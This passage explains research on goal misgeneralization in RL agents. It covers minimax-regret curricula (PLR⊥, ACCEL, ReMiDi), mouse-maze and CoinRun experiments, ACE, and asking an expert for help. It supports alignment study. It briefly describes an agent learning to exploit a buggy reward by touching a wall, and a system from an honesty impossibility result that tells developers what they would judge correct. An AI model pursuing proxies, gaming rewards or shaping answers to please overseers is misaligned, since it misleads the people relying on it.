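1. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can combine the best way of playing each level. That policy has no regret in any level, and therefore none on any distribution.
2. The worst-case regret of π is within ε of this minimum, so it is at most ε.
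3. The deployment distribution is one of those that the adversary could have chosen. The expected regret of π on it can't be higher than its worst-case regret, so it is also at most ε.
4. On any distribution, expected regret equals the best achievable average return minus the average return of π. This again follows because one policy can be optimal in every level at once. The average return of π in deployment is therefore at most ε below the best.

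Theorem 1 allows a policy within 0.01 of the best average return in training to lose more than 0.8 in deployment if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Theorem 2 limits the loss to 0.01 for a policy within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret. This second bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels or on the proxy, so it covers every proxy, as well as capability failures.

ε measures different things in the two theorems, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. In Theorem 1 it limits the average loss, so an agent may fail completely in one level out of a hundred. In Theorem 2 it limits the loss in every level, since the worst distribution can put all its weight on any one level. A mouse that ignored the cheese in one maze out of a million would have a worst-case regret of about 0.98, and Theorem 2 would not apply to it. The proof of Theorem 2 is short because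 its premise is already close to its conclusion. In practice, the guarantee depends on whether training can achieve a small ε in this stricter sense.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels, its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. This holds however the designer finds the policy.

### What the guarantee assumes

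The third step of the proof works only if the levels the agent meets in deployment are among those the adversary can choose. In standard CoinRun, a skilled agent that runs right has almost no regret on any level the generator can produce. It therefore satisfies the theorem, but the theorem does not cover levels with the coin elsewhere.

PLR⊥ is more restricted than the adversary in the theorem, because it can replay only levels that the generator has already drawn. Jiang and colleagues describe such methods as completely dependent on the quality of the generator's levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume access to distinguishing levels, since simulators and generative models can produce a very wide range of situations. That range helps with features that someone has thought to vary, but a simulator can produce millions of variations and still keep the one important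 feature fixed, as CoinRun's generator did.

Regret also depends on the reward function, so that function must be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Selecting for regret amplifies whatever behavior is rewarded in rare levels, including behavior rewarded by mistake. Suppose a programming error gives the mouse a reward of 5 for touching a certain wall in a few rare mazes. Domain randomization would give the mouse little reason to exploit the error. But if the mouse touches the wall once by accident, the max-latest estimator will record a return of 5, and the mouse will have a high estimated regret whenever it goes for the cheese instead. PLR⊥ would then replay these mazes until the mouse learned to go to the wall.

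A reward function may also not cover the new case. In Maze II, for example, nobody had specified whether colour or shape defined the target. Until someone does, regret in those mazes is undefined, so an adversary cannot maximize it.

The last assumption is that the policy and the adversary are both close to optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the levels it chooses always have an expected regret within η of the worst case, the most the policy can lose in deployment rises from ε to ε + η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is 0.06. But if the mouse runs to the corner and the buffer contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary may be missing a regret of 0.98, which would make the bound too large to be useful.

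The theoretical results for PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL hold at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Training is not guaranteed to get close to one, and Jiang and colleagues emphasize that they have not proved that it reaches one. Every update to the policy changes which levels have the highest regret, and the adversary may still be responding to the previous policy.

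### Regret that no policy can remove

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in. This holds in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, where the agent sees the whole map. When an agent sees less, two levels that require different actions can look the same, and then no policy can be optimal in both.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. If it goes left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1. No policy can guarantee a regret below 1, so this regret is called irreducible.

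For partially observable environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of their theorem:

V(π, Deploy) ≥ V*(Deploy) − ε − g

V* is now the best average return that any policy can achieve with the information it has. The extra term g is the smallest possible worst-case regret minus the smallest possible regret on the deployment distribution. If the agent will be deployed only in ordinary mazes that it could solve perfectly, but the adversary can also choose T-mazes, then g = 1 − 0 = 1.

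That is enough to make the guarantee useless in the example from Beukman and colleagues. The reward in their ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so failing in one gives a regret of at most 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze still has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest any agent can achieve. An ideal adversary would keep choosing only T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing more to learn. They call this regret stagnation. When they ran PLR⊥ with exact regret, it trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly in ordinary ones.

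A proxy goal could survive for the same reason. Running to an empty corner causes regret of less than 1, so levels with larger irreducible regret could displace the distinguishing levels from the buffer.

Limited vision does not always have this effect. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible if two conditions hold: some policy can do so, and the difference between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The cheese mazes meet the second condition, because success is worth between 0.88 and 1 and failure is worth 0. They also meet the first if a mouse that sees only its surroundings can always find reachable cheese in time by searching. That mouse's regret is at most 0.12, whereas a mouse that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.88. The minimax regret policy would therefore reach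 the cheese in every solvable maze, though perhaps slowly.

To deal with the remaining cases, Beukman and colleagues minimize worst-case regret in stages. Their algorithm, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), works as follows in their experiments with PLR⊥:

1. Run PLR⊥ for a fixed time with one buffer, which fills up with the levels of highest regret.
2. Start a second buffer, and reject any level that looks the same to the agent throughout as levels in the first.
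3. Continue training on the second buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of episodes that could not have occurred in the earlier levels. This approximately preserves what the agent does in those levels.
4. Repeat with further buffers.

In the ideal version, each stage keeps the worst-case regret from the earlier stages and either lowers the highest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

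A game with 64 levers shows the difference. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives −1. In some levels the agent is told which lever is correct. In the rest it has to guess, and all rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing averages about −9.7 when the best possible reward is 10, an irreducible regret of nearly 20. In levels where the agent is told the answer, its regret can't exceed 2. PLR⊥ therefore trained almost entirely on guessing and failed to learn to pull the correct lever when told which one it was. ReMiDi moved on to the levels with known answers after the first stage and solved them perfectly. When guessing, both methods were right about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate.

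ReMiDi demonstrates the principle but is less useful as a practical tool. It requires knowing which sequences of observations could occur in which levels, which Beukman and colleagues could compute exactly in their games but which would be hard to compute in a complex one. They designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret and say that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect regret estimates make it less harmful. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and environments become more complex. They did not test ReMiDi on proxy goals, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to close the gap in their own bound.

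### Why not minimize the lowest return?

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the agent's return is lowest, without estimating what the best policy could have achieved. The matching objective, maximin return, is to make the worst-case return as high as possible. A mouse that runs to an empty corner gets a return of 0, so this adversary could also choose the distinguishing levels.

The return is also 0 in a maze where walls block off the cheese. This happens in about 18% of the usual levels in Cheese in the Corner, because a few walls can close off a corner. If the adversary can choose such a maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. The maximin standard therefore ranks a mouse that always finds reachable cheese equally with one that always runs to the corner. Regret distinguishes them, because an unsolvable maze has a regret of 0 for both.

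Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The levels with the lowest achievable return set a floor, and a policy can satisfy the maximin objective while only reaching that floor in every other level, even where much higher returns are possible.

How serious this problem is depends on the game. If a designer removed every unsolvable maze from Cheese in the Corner, the best possible return in each remaining maze would be at least 0.88. A maximin policy would have to earn at least 0.88 in every maze, so it would have to reach the cheese. Removing unsolvable levels would not be enough in Keys and Chests, because some solvable levels have only one reachable chest, which limits the return there to about 1. In a level with three reachable chests, an agent could open one promptly, spend the rest of the episode collecting keys, and still meet the maximin standard with a regret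 of about 2.

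## What happened when regret-driven training was tested

Theorem 2 assumes a perfect adversary and an agent with almost no regret in any level, but no real training run meets either condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with domain randomization in three small games to find out how much protection remains without those conditions. They controlled how often the training levels separated the goal from the proxy.

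### The three games

In each game, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid, one square per step, for at most 128 steps. Nearly every square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse observes the whole map as a stack of grids of zeros and ones: one for the walls, one for its own position and the rest for objects. The games are remakes of Maze I, Maze II and Keys and Chests, and each has two level generators:

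| Game | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | The episode ends early if the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | reaches the cheese |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on the same square | cheese and dish placed independently | reaches the cheese or the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | has opened three chests |

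A mouse that finds the corner empty can still look for the cheese, but one that touches an empty dish cannot. In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests, so a mouse that pursues it still opens chests, though later or less often than it could. Separate grids show the keys in the maze and the keys the mouse is carrying, which should prevent the confusion that led agents in the original game to chase the keys in their own inventory.

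The researchers trained agents with PLR⊥ and ACCEL on the same mixtures as in the domain-randomization runs, from 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, plus 0% and 100%. They ran both methods with the max-latest estimator and with the exact oracle-latest one. With every method, agents trained for 200 million time steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The agents then played 512 steps in each of the 256 test levels, enough for at least four episodes per level.

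### How the methods compared

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with less, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator was the most robust, with agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, including 0.001%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rank PLR⊥ with max-latest as the least robust combination overall, although ACCEL with max-latest did worse in Keys and Chests.

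The regret-trained agents that failed were still competent. Like those trained by domain randomization, they earned high returns on the usual levels of the cheese games, and in the distinguishing levels they mostly reached the corner or the dish.

Extra input channels made the proxy, the dish, more conspicuous, but the regret-based methods performed about as well as before, and the adversary amplified the distinguishing levels to the same extent. This makes sense because a mouse that follows the dish away from the cheese loses the same reward however many channels show the dish.

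The researchers also found that the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, except in Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator. Their counts are approximate. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they counted a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese was away from the corner, even if walls made it unreachable. The error is probably small, because the regret-based methods soon removed levels with unreachable cheese from their buffers.

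No other group appears to have published a replication of these results by October 2026. The later maze experiments by Brown and Young did not select levels by regret.

### How a few levels become many

The published settings allow an estimate of how many distinguishing levels each method encountered in a run of 200 million steps. The estimates below assume that each batch of new levels contains 256 levels, one for each maze running in parallel.

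| Method | New levels from the generator | Distinguishing, at a 0.1% share | Distinguishing, at a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.6 million | 1,600 | 16 |
| PLR⊥ | 3.1 million | 3,100 | 31 |
| ACCEL | 1.6 million | 1,600 | 16 |

If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, PLR⊥ would find 3,100 of them by the end of the run, enough to fill three quarters of its 4,096-level buffer. If only 0.001% are, it would find 31, which would fill less than 1% of the buffer.

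If PLR⊥ kept those 31 levels and replayed everything in the buffer equally often, they would account for about 0.4% of training on average, or 760,000 steps, since the levels arrive gradually. Domain randomization would train for only about 2,000 steps on distinguishing levels at the same share. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization failed with about 200,000 such steps and recovered with 1.5 million, so 760,000 may or may not be enough. The true figure could be higher, because PLR⊥ favours levels with high estimated regret. It could be lower, because the estimator may miss some of these levels and others will leave the buffer once the agent has learned them.

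At 0.001%, ACCEL would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels from the generator, the same number as domain randomization. Its agents still succeeded with the oracle-latest estimator, while those trained by domain randomization failed.

The difference must come from the edited copies, which in the main version of ACCEL keep the cheese where it was. If each replay cycle takes 256 levels, or one sixteenth of the buffer, and adds an edited copy of each, the number of distinguishing levels can grow by a sixteenth per cycle. At that rate, the descendants of a single distinguishing level could fill the buffer in about 140 of the run's roughly 6,100 cycles. This ideal case assumes that every copy has enough regret to enter the buffer and that only usual levels leave it. Even at a much slower rate, a handful of levels could grow into thousands before the run ended.

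When the share of levels in which the proxy earns less than the full reward is exactly zero, PLR⊥ and the main version of ACCEL have no such levels to copy, and their agents pursue the proxy.

### Letting the edits move the cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested three versions of ACCEL whose edits could create distinguishing levels. All four versions make 12 edits to each copy. In Cheese in the Corner, they differ as follows:

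| Version | What the edits do to the cheese |
|---|---|
| Identity (the main version) | never move it |
| Constant | the last edit moves it to a random square with probability alpha, and otherwise to the corner |
| Binomial | each edit has a 1-in-12 chance of moving it by the same rule |
| Unrestricted | the last edit always moves it to a random square |

The constant version was less robust than the identity version, even though it can create distinguishing levels. When alpha is 0.01%, it returns the cheese to the corner in 9,999 of 10,000 copies, so it can rarely build on a distinguishing level. The binomial version leaves the cheese where it is in about 35% of copies, since (11/12)¹² ≈ 0.35, and its results fell between the other two. When alpha is low, the ability to copy distinguishing levels therefore helps much more than the ability to create them at the rate alpha.

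The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels whatever the training mixture was, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced no such levels. It needed no information about the tendency of mice to run to the corner, but a person did have to include the cheese's position among the things it could edit.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, choosing levels by estimated regret (ACCEL with the max-latest estimator) did worse than choosing them at random (domain randomization). ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used the exact estimator, which suggests that inaccurate regret estimates caused the poor result.

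For example, suppose a mouse in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests always spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest. Its highest and latest returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0, although its true regret is nearly 2. In a usual level, with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same mouse once opened three chests but now opens two. Its estimated regret there is about 1, so the adversary will select the usual level, where the mouse already does fairly well.

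Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar explanation. A mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, because chests are much rarer there, so the estimate doesn't reflect the return the mouse could have achieved. They think ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse, because its edits can create more of the levels that the estimator has wrongly rated highly.

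The same weakness mattered less in Cheese in the Corner, where a single success shows nearly the full return available. In Keys and Chests, the mouse would have to open all three chests promptly in at least one episode to show as much. The researchers suggest estimating the best return with either a separately trained network, as PAIRED does with its antagonist, or the critic's predictions.

### Cheese that the agents still missed

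When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 different squares of one maze, agents trained with the more advanced methods found it in more places, but some still missed it in others. An agent that ignores reachable cheese in 3 of the 122 places loses only about 2.5% of its average return, but that is enough to put it outside the guarantee of Theorem 2. The test used one maze and one trained agent per setting, so it is unclear how common such failures are.

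A perfect adversary would choose exactly these levels, but a real one can choose only from its buffer, and 4,096 levels cannot cover every combination of walls, starting position and cheese location. The agent still has to generalize from the levels it has practised, as it does under domain randomization. Regret-based selection only gives it a more useful set of levels to generalize from.

The runs that kept the cheese in a region near the corner during training tested this kind of generalization, because the cheese could be anywhere in the test levels. Domain randomization failed for every region size. The regret-based methods chose the restricted distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, and in some cases their agents also found cheese outside the training region.

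Those successes go beyond Theorem 2, which covers only levels that the adversary can choose. The failures may occur because a mouse that goes to the corner first loses very little reward when the cheese is nearby. Once the mouse has learned to search near the corner, the adversary has almost no regret left to find, even if the mouse would ignore cheese on the other side of the maze.

### Selecting for low returns instead

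Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the simpler adversary that minimizes the agent's return. They replaced the regret estimate in PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL with the negative of the agent's latest return, then trained agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. These agents did badly in both the distinguishing levels and the usual ones, which is a capability failure.

In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the usual levels the generator produces. The proportion was somewhat lower when distinguishing levels were common, probably because walls are less likely to cut off cheese away from the corner, but it was still about half at its lowest.

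The researchers think training failed mainly because the buffer filled with levels, both solvable and unsolvable, in which the mouse never received a reward. An untrained mouse gets no reward in many solvable mazes, and this adversary cannot distinguish these from unsolvable ones. Without any reward, PPO has no successful episodes to learn from.

The max-latest estimator avoids this problem by giving unsolvable mazes an estimate of zero. But it also gives zero to a solvable maze where the mouse always runs to an empty corner, because the returns are the same in both cases.

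### The extra computing time

PLR⊥ and ACCEL each play about 600 million steps but learn from only 200 million, because they play the other episodes only to score levels. In Keys and Chests, a run took about 110 minutes with regret-based methods and 60 with domain randomization. All the experiments together used almost 3,900 hours on A100 graphics processors.

In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization would mostly not do as well as the regret-based methods even with the same amount of computing. Its extended runs of 1.5 billion steps were well over twice as long as needed to match their computing, and at shares below 0.1% they still fell short of most of those methods. The researchers report no such long runs for the other two games.

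### Newer ways of scoring levels

The gap between the max-latest and oracle-latest results suggests that better estimates of regret would help. Researchers have since proposed new ways of scoring levels, though some measure how much the agent can learn from a level instead of its regret there.

One such score is learnability. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its episodes in a level, the learnability of the level is

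p(1 − p)

Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Rutherford and colleagues, which found that two common regret estimators, MaxMC and positive value loss, correlate poorly with learnability. Positive value loss counts only outcomes that were better than the critic predicted. Selecting levels directly by learnability often worked better.

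However, learnability has a serious drawback for proxy goals. The table compares the scores for a maze where the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse either takes the shortest route to it or misses it.

| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | True regret | Max-latest estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 time in 50 | 0.96 | 0 until the first success, then about 0.96 | 0.02 |
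| half the time | 0.49 | about 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 49 times in 50 | 0.02 | about 0.02 | 0.02 |

Learnability gives the same score to a mouse that almost always misses the cheese and one that almost always finds it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes it for assigning zero to cases that are difficult but feasible. A maze in which the mouse always runs to the empty corner is one such case. Learnability could still help once the mouse starts to choose the cheese some of the time, because it gives those levels higher scores.

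Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the target. Their starting point is that a policy could repeat the first k steps of an episode and then continue as the current policy would. If the game is deterministic and the critic's estimates V are accurate, the best possible return is at least as high as the return from doing this. Choosing the most favourable k gives a lower bound on the regret:

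regret ≥ maxₖ [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)] − V(s₀)

For example, if the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 after five steps without reward, the regret is at least about 0.5. The full score, Maximised Negative Advantage, compares the best point within a stretch of steps with the outcome at the end of that stretch, and does this throughout the episode. It is therefore high when an episode turns out worse than it had looked earlier.

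Maximised Negative Advantage could help detect a proxy goal even if the critic has learned the proxy too. Suppose the critic predicts 0.95 as the mouse approaches an empty corner, but only 0.1 after the mouse has waited there. Maximised Negative Advantage would be high because of this drop, whereas positive value loss ignores outcomes that are worse than predicted. If the critic kept predicting a reward, as the CoinRun critic might near the end wall, there would be no drop to detect.

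But Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, because errors by the critic could otherwise give unsolvable levels a high score. This would discard every maze in which the mouse always runs to the empty corner. They are mainly concerned with a different kind of rare level, such as a maze in which the agent must find a key to get past a locked door. They report that the new score works better than earlier estimates. They also train a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it, which helps most in large environments.

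Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much the agent's network changes when it trains there. The algorithm makes a trial update, measures the change in the parameters w, and then discards the update:

score = ‖w_new − w_old‖² / step size

The justification is a first-order approximation. For a small update, the improvement in return is roughly the gradient of the return multiplied by the change in the parameters. If the update follows the gradient, the change equals the step size times the gradient, so the improvement is proportional to the squared size of the change. On unfamiliar levels of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-based tasks, PACE averaged 0.964 over the middle half of the results, compared with 0.808 for the best competing method.

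A simple calculation suggests that PACE would also have trouble with a consistent proxy goal. If a mouse has a single parameter w and goes to the cheese with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and otherwise to the corner, the gradient of its expected return is proportional to p(1 − p). PACE's score is then proportional to the square of learnability, and is almost zero for a mouse that hardly ever goes to the cheese. This is only a rough guide, because a real network has millions of parameters and noisy updates.

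One way around the problem is to give the agent hints. *SPADE* (2026) describes a method for language-model agents in which a designer model creates tasks and writes a short hint for each. The method estimates regret as the agent's average reward with the hint minus its average reward without it. Tasks the agent can solve only with the hint score high, and tasks it fails either way score low. This can separate some solvable tasks from unsolvable ones even if the agent has never succeeded unaided, which max-latest and learnability cannot do. The method requires good hints and an agent that can follow them. Some hints misled the smaller models, and the estimated regret was sometimes negative.

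Nobody appears to have tested any of these newer scores on proxy goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that learnability had not been studied for this purpose, and the main results from Mead and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues concern success in unfamiliar levels, not which goal an agent pursues when it fails. The three mouse games would be a convenient first test, because a program can compute the exact regret in them and show which distinguishing levels a new score misses.

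## When no rewarded training level separates the goal from the proxy

Selecting levels by regret doesn't help if every rewarded level is non-distinguishing, because an agent that competently pursues the proxy then has almost no regret on any of them. This can happen when the designer can't change a generator that keeps the goal and the proxy together, as CoinRun's did. It can also happen when the designer has levels that separate the two but no reliable reward for them, perhaps because nobody has decided what should count as success. Maze II's yellow gem and red line are an example.

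The guarantee for regret-based training assumes that neither situation occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

More reward on such levels would not determine whether the agent learns the goal or the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result about honesty, that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. One system might give its best guess about the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge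 correct. If the developers' judgements are right throughout training, both systems earn the same reward.

The theorem doesn't rule out getting an honest system by luck, or by a method that uses something besides behaviour. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun might happen to learn to pursue coins. To make this more likely, the designer has to supply information that the rewards don't contain.

### Candidate goals from levels without rewards

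Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested one way of doing this. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) uses levels in which the coin has moved but the agent receives no reward. It works in five steps:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations brought a reward and which did not. Each record contains the last two images, because the character has momentum, and a grey bar whose shade indicates the action.
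2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. Compare these images with the earlier records and construct two candidate reward functions that both fit the rewards from training. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate and ask which one represents success.
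5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as the reward function.

The agent can also skip the question and maximize the average of the two candidates, a hedge that Armstrong and colleagues call the prudent version.

Step 3 is the most important, but ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it constructs the candidates. The paper does say that ACE uses diversification, and other researchers have published methods for that. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network with several outputs. Every output has to fit the labelled training data, but training penalizes outputs whose predictions on a set of unlabelled data are informative about each other. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains several models that fit the labelled data but whose predictions differ as much as possible on data from outside the training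 distribution.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, a network that detects coins and one that detects the end wall can make the same predictions about reward. Unlabelled levels with moved coins include images of a coin without the wall and of the wall without a coin. An algorithm that looks for disagreement can separate the two detectors on these images without knowing which is right. According to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), earlier methods based on disagreement need a separate set of such unlabelled examples.

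ACE therefore still needs levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, but it doesn't need rewards for them. It needs only 50 such levels, or at most 2,500 time steps, to form its candidates. By comparison, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of their training levels, the agent had about 2,000 rewarded levels of this kind.

A single answer is enough in step 4 because ACE picks images on which the candidates differ. Labelling examples at random would take longer. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives a number of random labels that is enough to identify the best of N outputs with probability at least 1 − δ:

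m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best and second-best outputs. With two candidates, Δ = 0.5 and a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the formula gives about 35 labels.

### How well ACE did

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on as many levels and for as long as in the original experiment. They tested agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins and compared the agents with a simple baseline that alternates at random between three ways of moving right.

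| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, hedging between both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

More than half the coins lie where a character running right will touch them, so an agent could reach a success rate of 59% without pursuing coins. The researchers suggest that the standard agent beat the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. These scores aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

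With 50,000 test levels, sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points. But the paper gives one score for each type of agent and mentions no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary with the random seed. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on levels with moved coins. This practice was only 0.05% as long as the original training, so it probably doesn't explain a difference of more than 12 points by itself.

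The agents' behaviour also suggests that the goal changed. In one level, both agents passed the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another, the standard agent got stuck to the left of some monsters, but the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin next to them.

ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't separate levels in which the agent died from those in which it ran past the coin. Armstrong and colleagues write that the algorithm "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation". Their evidence comes from one game with two obvious candidate goals, and it was produced by the algorithm's developers (Armstrong and a co-author work at the company Aligned AI). Other researchers cannot check the key step while it remains proprietary.

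The method could fail in several ways. If the coin is also the only yellow object in the unlabelled levels, those levels can't separate "get the coin" from "get the yellow object". The intended goal might not be among the candidates, since ACE produced only two. The person might also choose an image because of a different feature than the one the candidate reward function responds to.

Hedging doesn't require asking a person, but it works only if the agent can achieve both goals. If touching the coin ends the level, as in standard CoinRun, the agent can earn both rewards only by running to the wall first and then coming back for the coin, which gives it more chances to die. This might be one reason the hedging agent scored lower. If the goals conflicted directly, maximizing the average of their rewards could mean sacrificing the intended goal.

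### Asking an expert for help

If a designer has no levels that separate the goal from the proxy before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun. The researchers used PPO to train a "weak" agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. They ran the weak agent on levels with randomly placed coins, using 1,000 different seeds. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that time step.

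The agent needs a rule for when to ask for help. The researchers first tried five measures of its uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely action. They recorded these values in ordinary levels and used percentiles as thresholds. For example, the agent might ask whenever this probability fell below the 20th percentile from training. With this rule, it asked in about 20% of time steps.

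All five measures improved on playing without help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. An agent that has learned to go right would be expected to do this, because a coin in an unusual place doesn't make it less certain about its next action. It would be less certain at a wall with no coin, which it never had to deal with in training.

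Late requests for help can still work in CoinRun because the expert can lead the character back to the coin. They would be much less useful if the expert could not undo the first mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar observations directly with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar examples close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. They applied it both to the raw images and to the weak agent's internal representation of them, taken from the layer before its output. It worked better on the internal representation than on the raw images, where it did only slightly better than the measures of uncertainty, possibly because a coin occupies so few pixels.

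None of these methods beat asking at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the agents that relied on uncertainty and about as well as those that used Deep SVDD. Random requests have an advantage because they are spread over the whole level, whereas an agent that asks only at the wall gets no help near the coin. If an agent spends five steps near a coin and asks at random 20% of the time, the expert chooses at least one of those actions with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

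To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two networks on the test levels to decide when to request help. This would be impossible in practice because it uses rewards the designer is assumed not to have. Both networks far outperformed the other methods and even the expert playing alone. The network that was given the raw images requested help in 11.4% of time steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The network that was given only the weak agent's internal representation requested help in 6.1% of time steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels were.

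Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal representation does not capture the coin's existence. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment shows only that one training run did not result in any use of information about the coin in one late layer. An earlier layer may still represent the coin. Mini and colleagues' maze network did represent the cheese in an earlier layer, but that network was rewarded during training for finding the cheese.

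The expert's actions replace the missing reward here, so the method needs an expert that already behaves correctly in the unfamiliar levels. In the experiment, the expert had been trained on such levels with rewards. The weak agent learned nothing from the help, so it would need the same amount of help again in the next level.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control. It tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of policies trained directly on the test conditions.

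Proxy goals are a particular problem for the researchers' method of choosing between policies before deployment. The trained agent hasn't encountered the expert or the test levels, so the researchers simulate both. They use the training levels as the test, the trained agent as the expert, and a weaker agent trained on fewer levels as the one that needs help. This is a reasonable way to simulate capability failures. But if the trained agent has learned to run right, the simulated expert also runs right, which earns full reward on ordinary levels. The simulation therefore can't show whether a policy would ask for help near a misplaced coin.

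### Stating the task in words

A designer could also tell the agent what the task is. Starace explored this in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe as an attempt to influence the agent's inductive bias with written task descriptions. The policy becomes

π(a | s, z)

where a is the action, s is the observation and z is an encoding of the instruction. The agent has to train on several tasks, because otherwise it could ignore the instruction without losing any reward. Starace used BabyAI, a gridworld in which agents follow written instructions. The project's demonstration videos, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, include the instructions "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb".

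Starace's argument is that rewards are a poor language for describing a task. If H stands for entropy, a measure of how much information a message carries on average, he expects that

H(task expressed as rewards) < H(task expressed in words) ≤ H(task)

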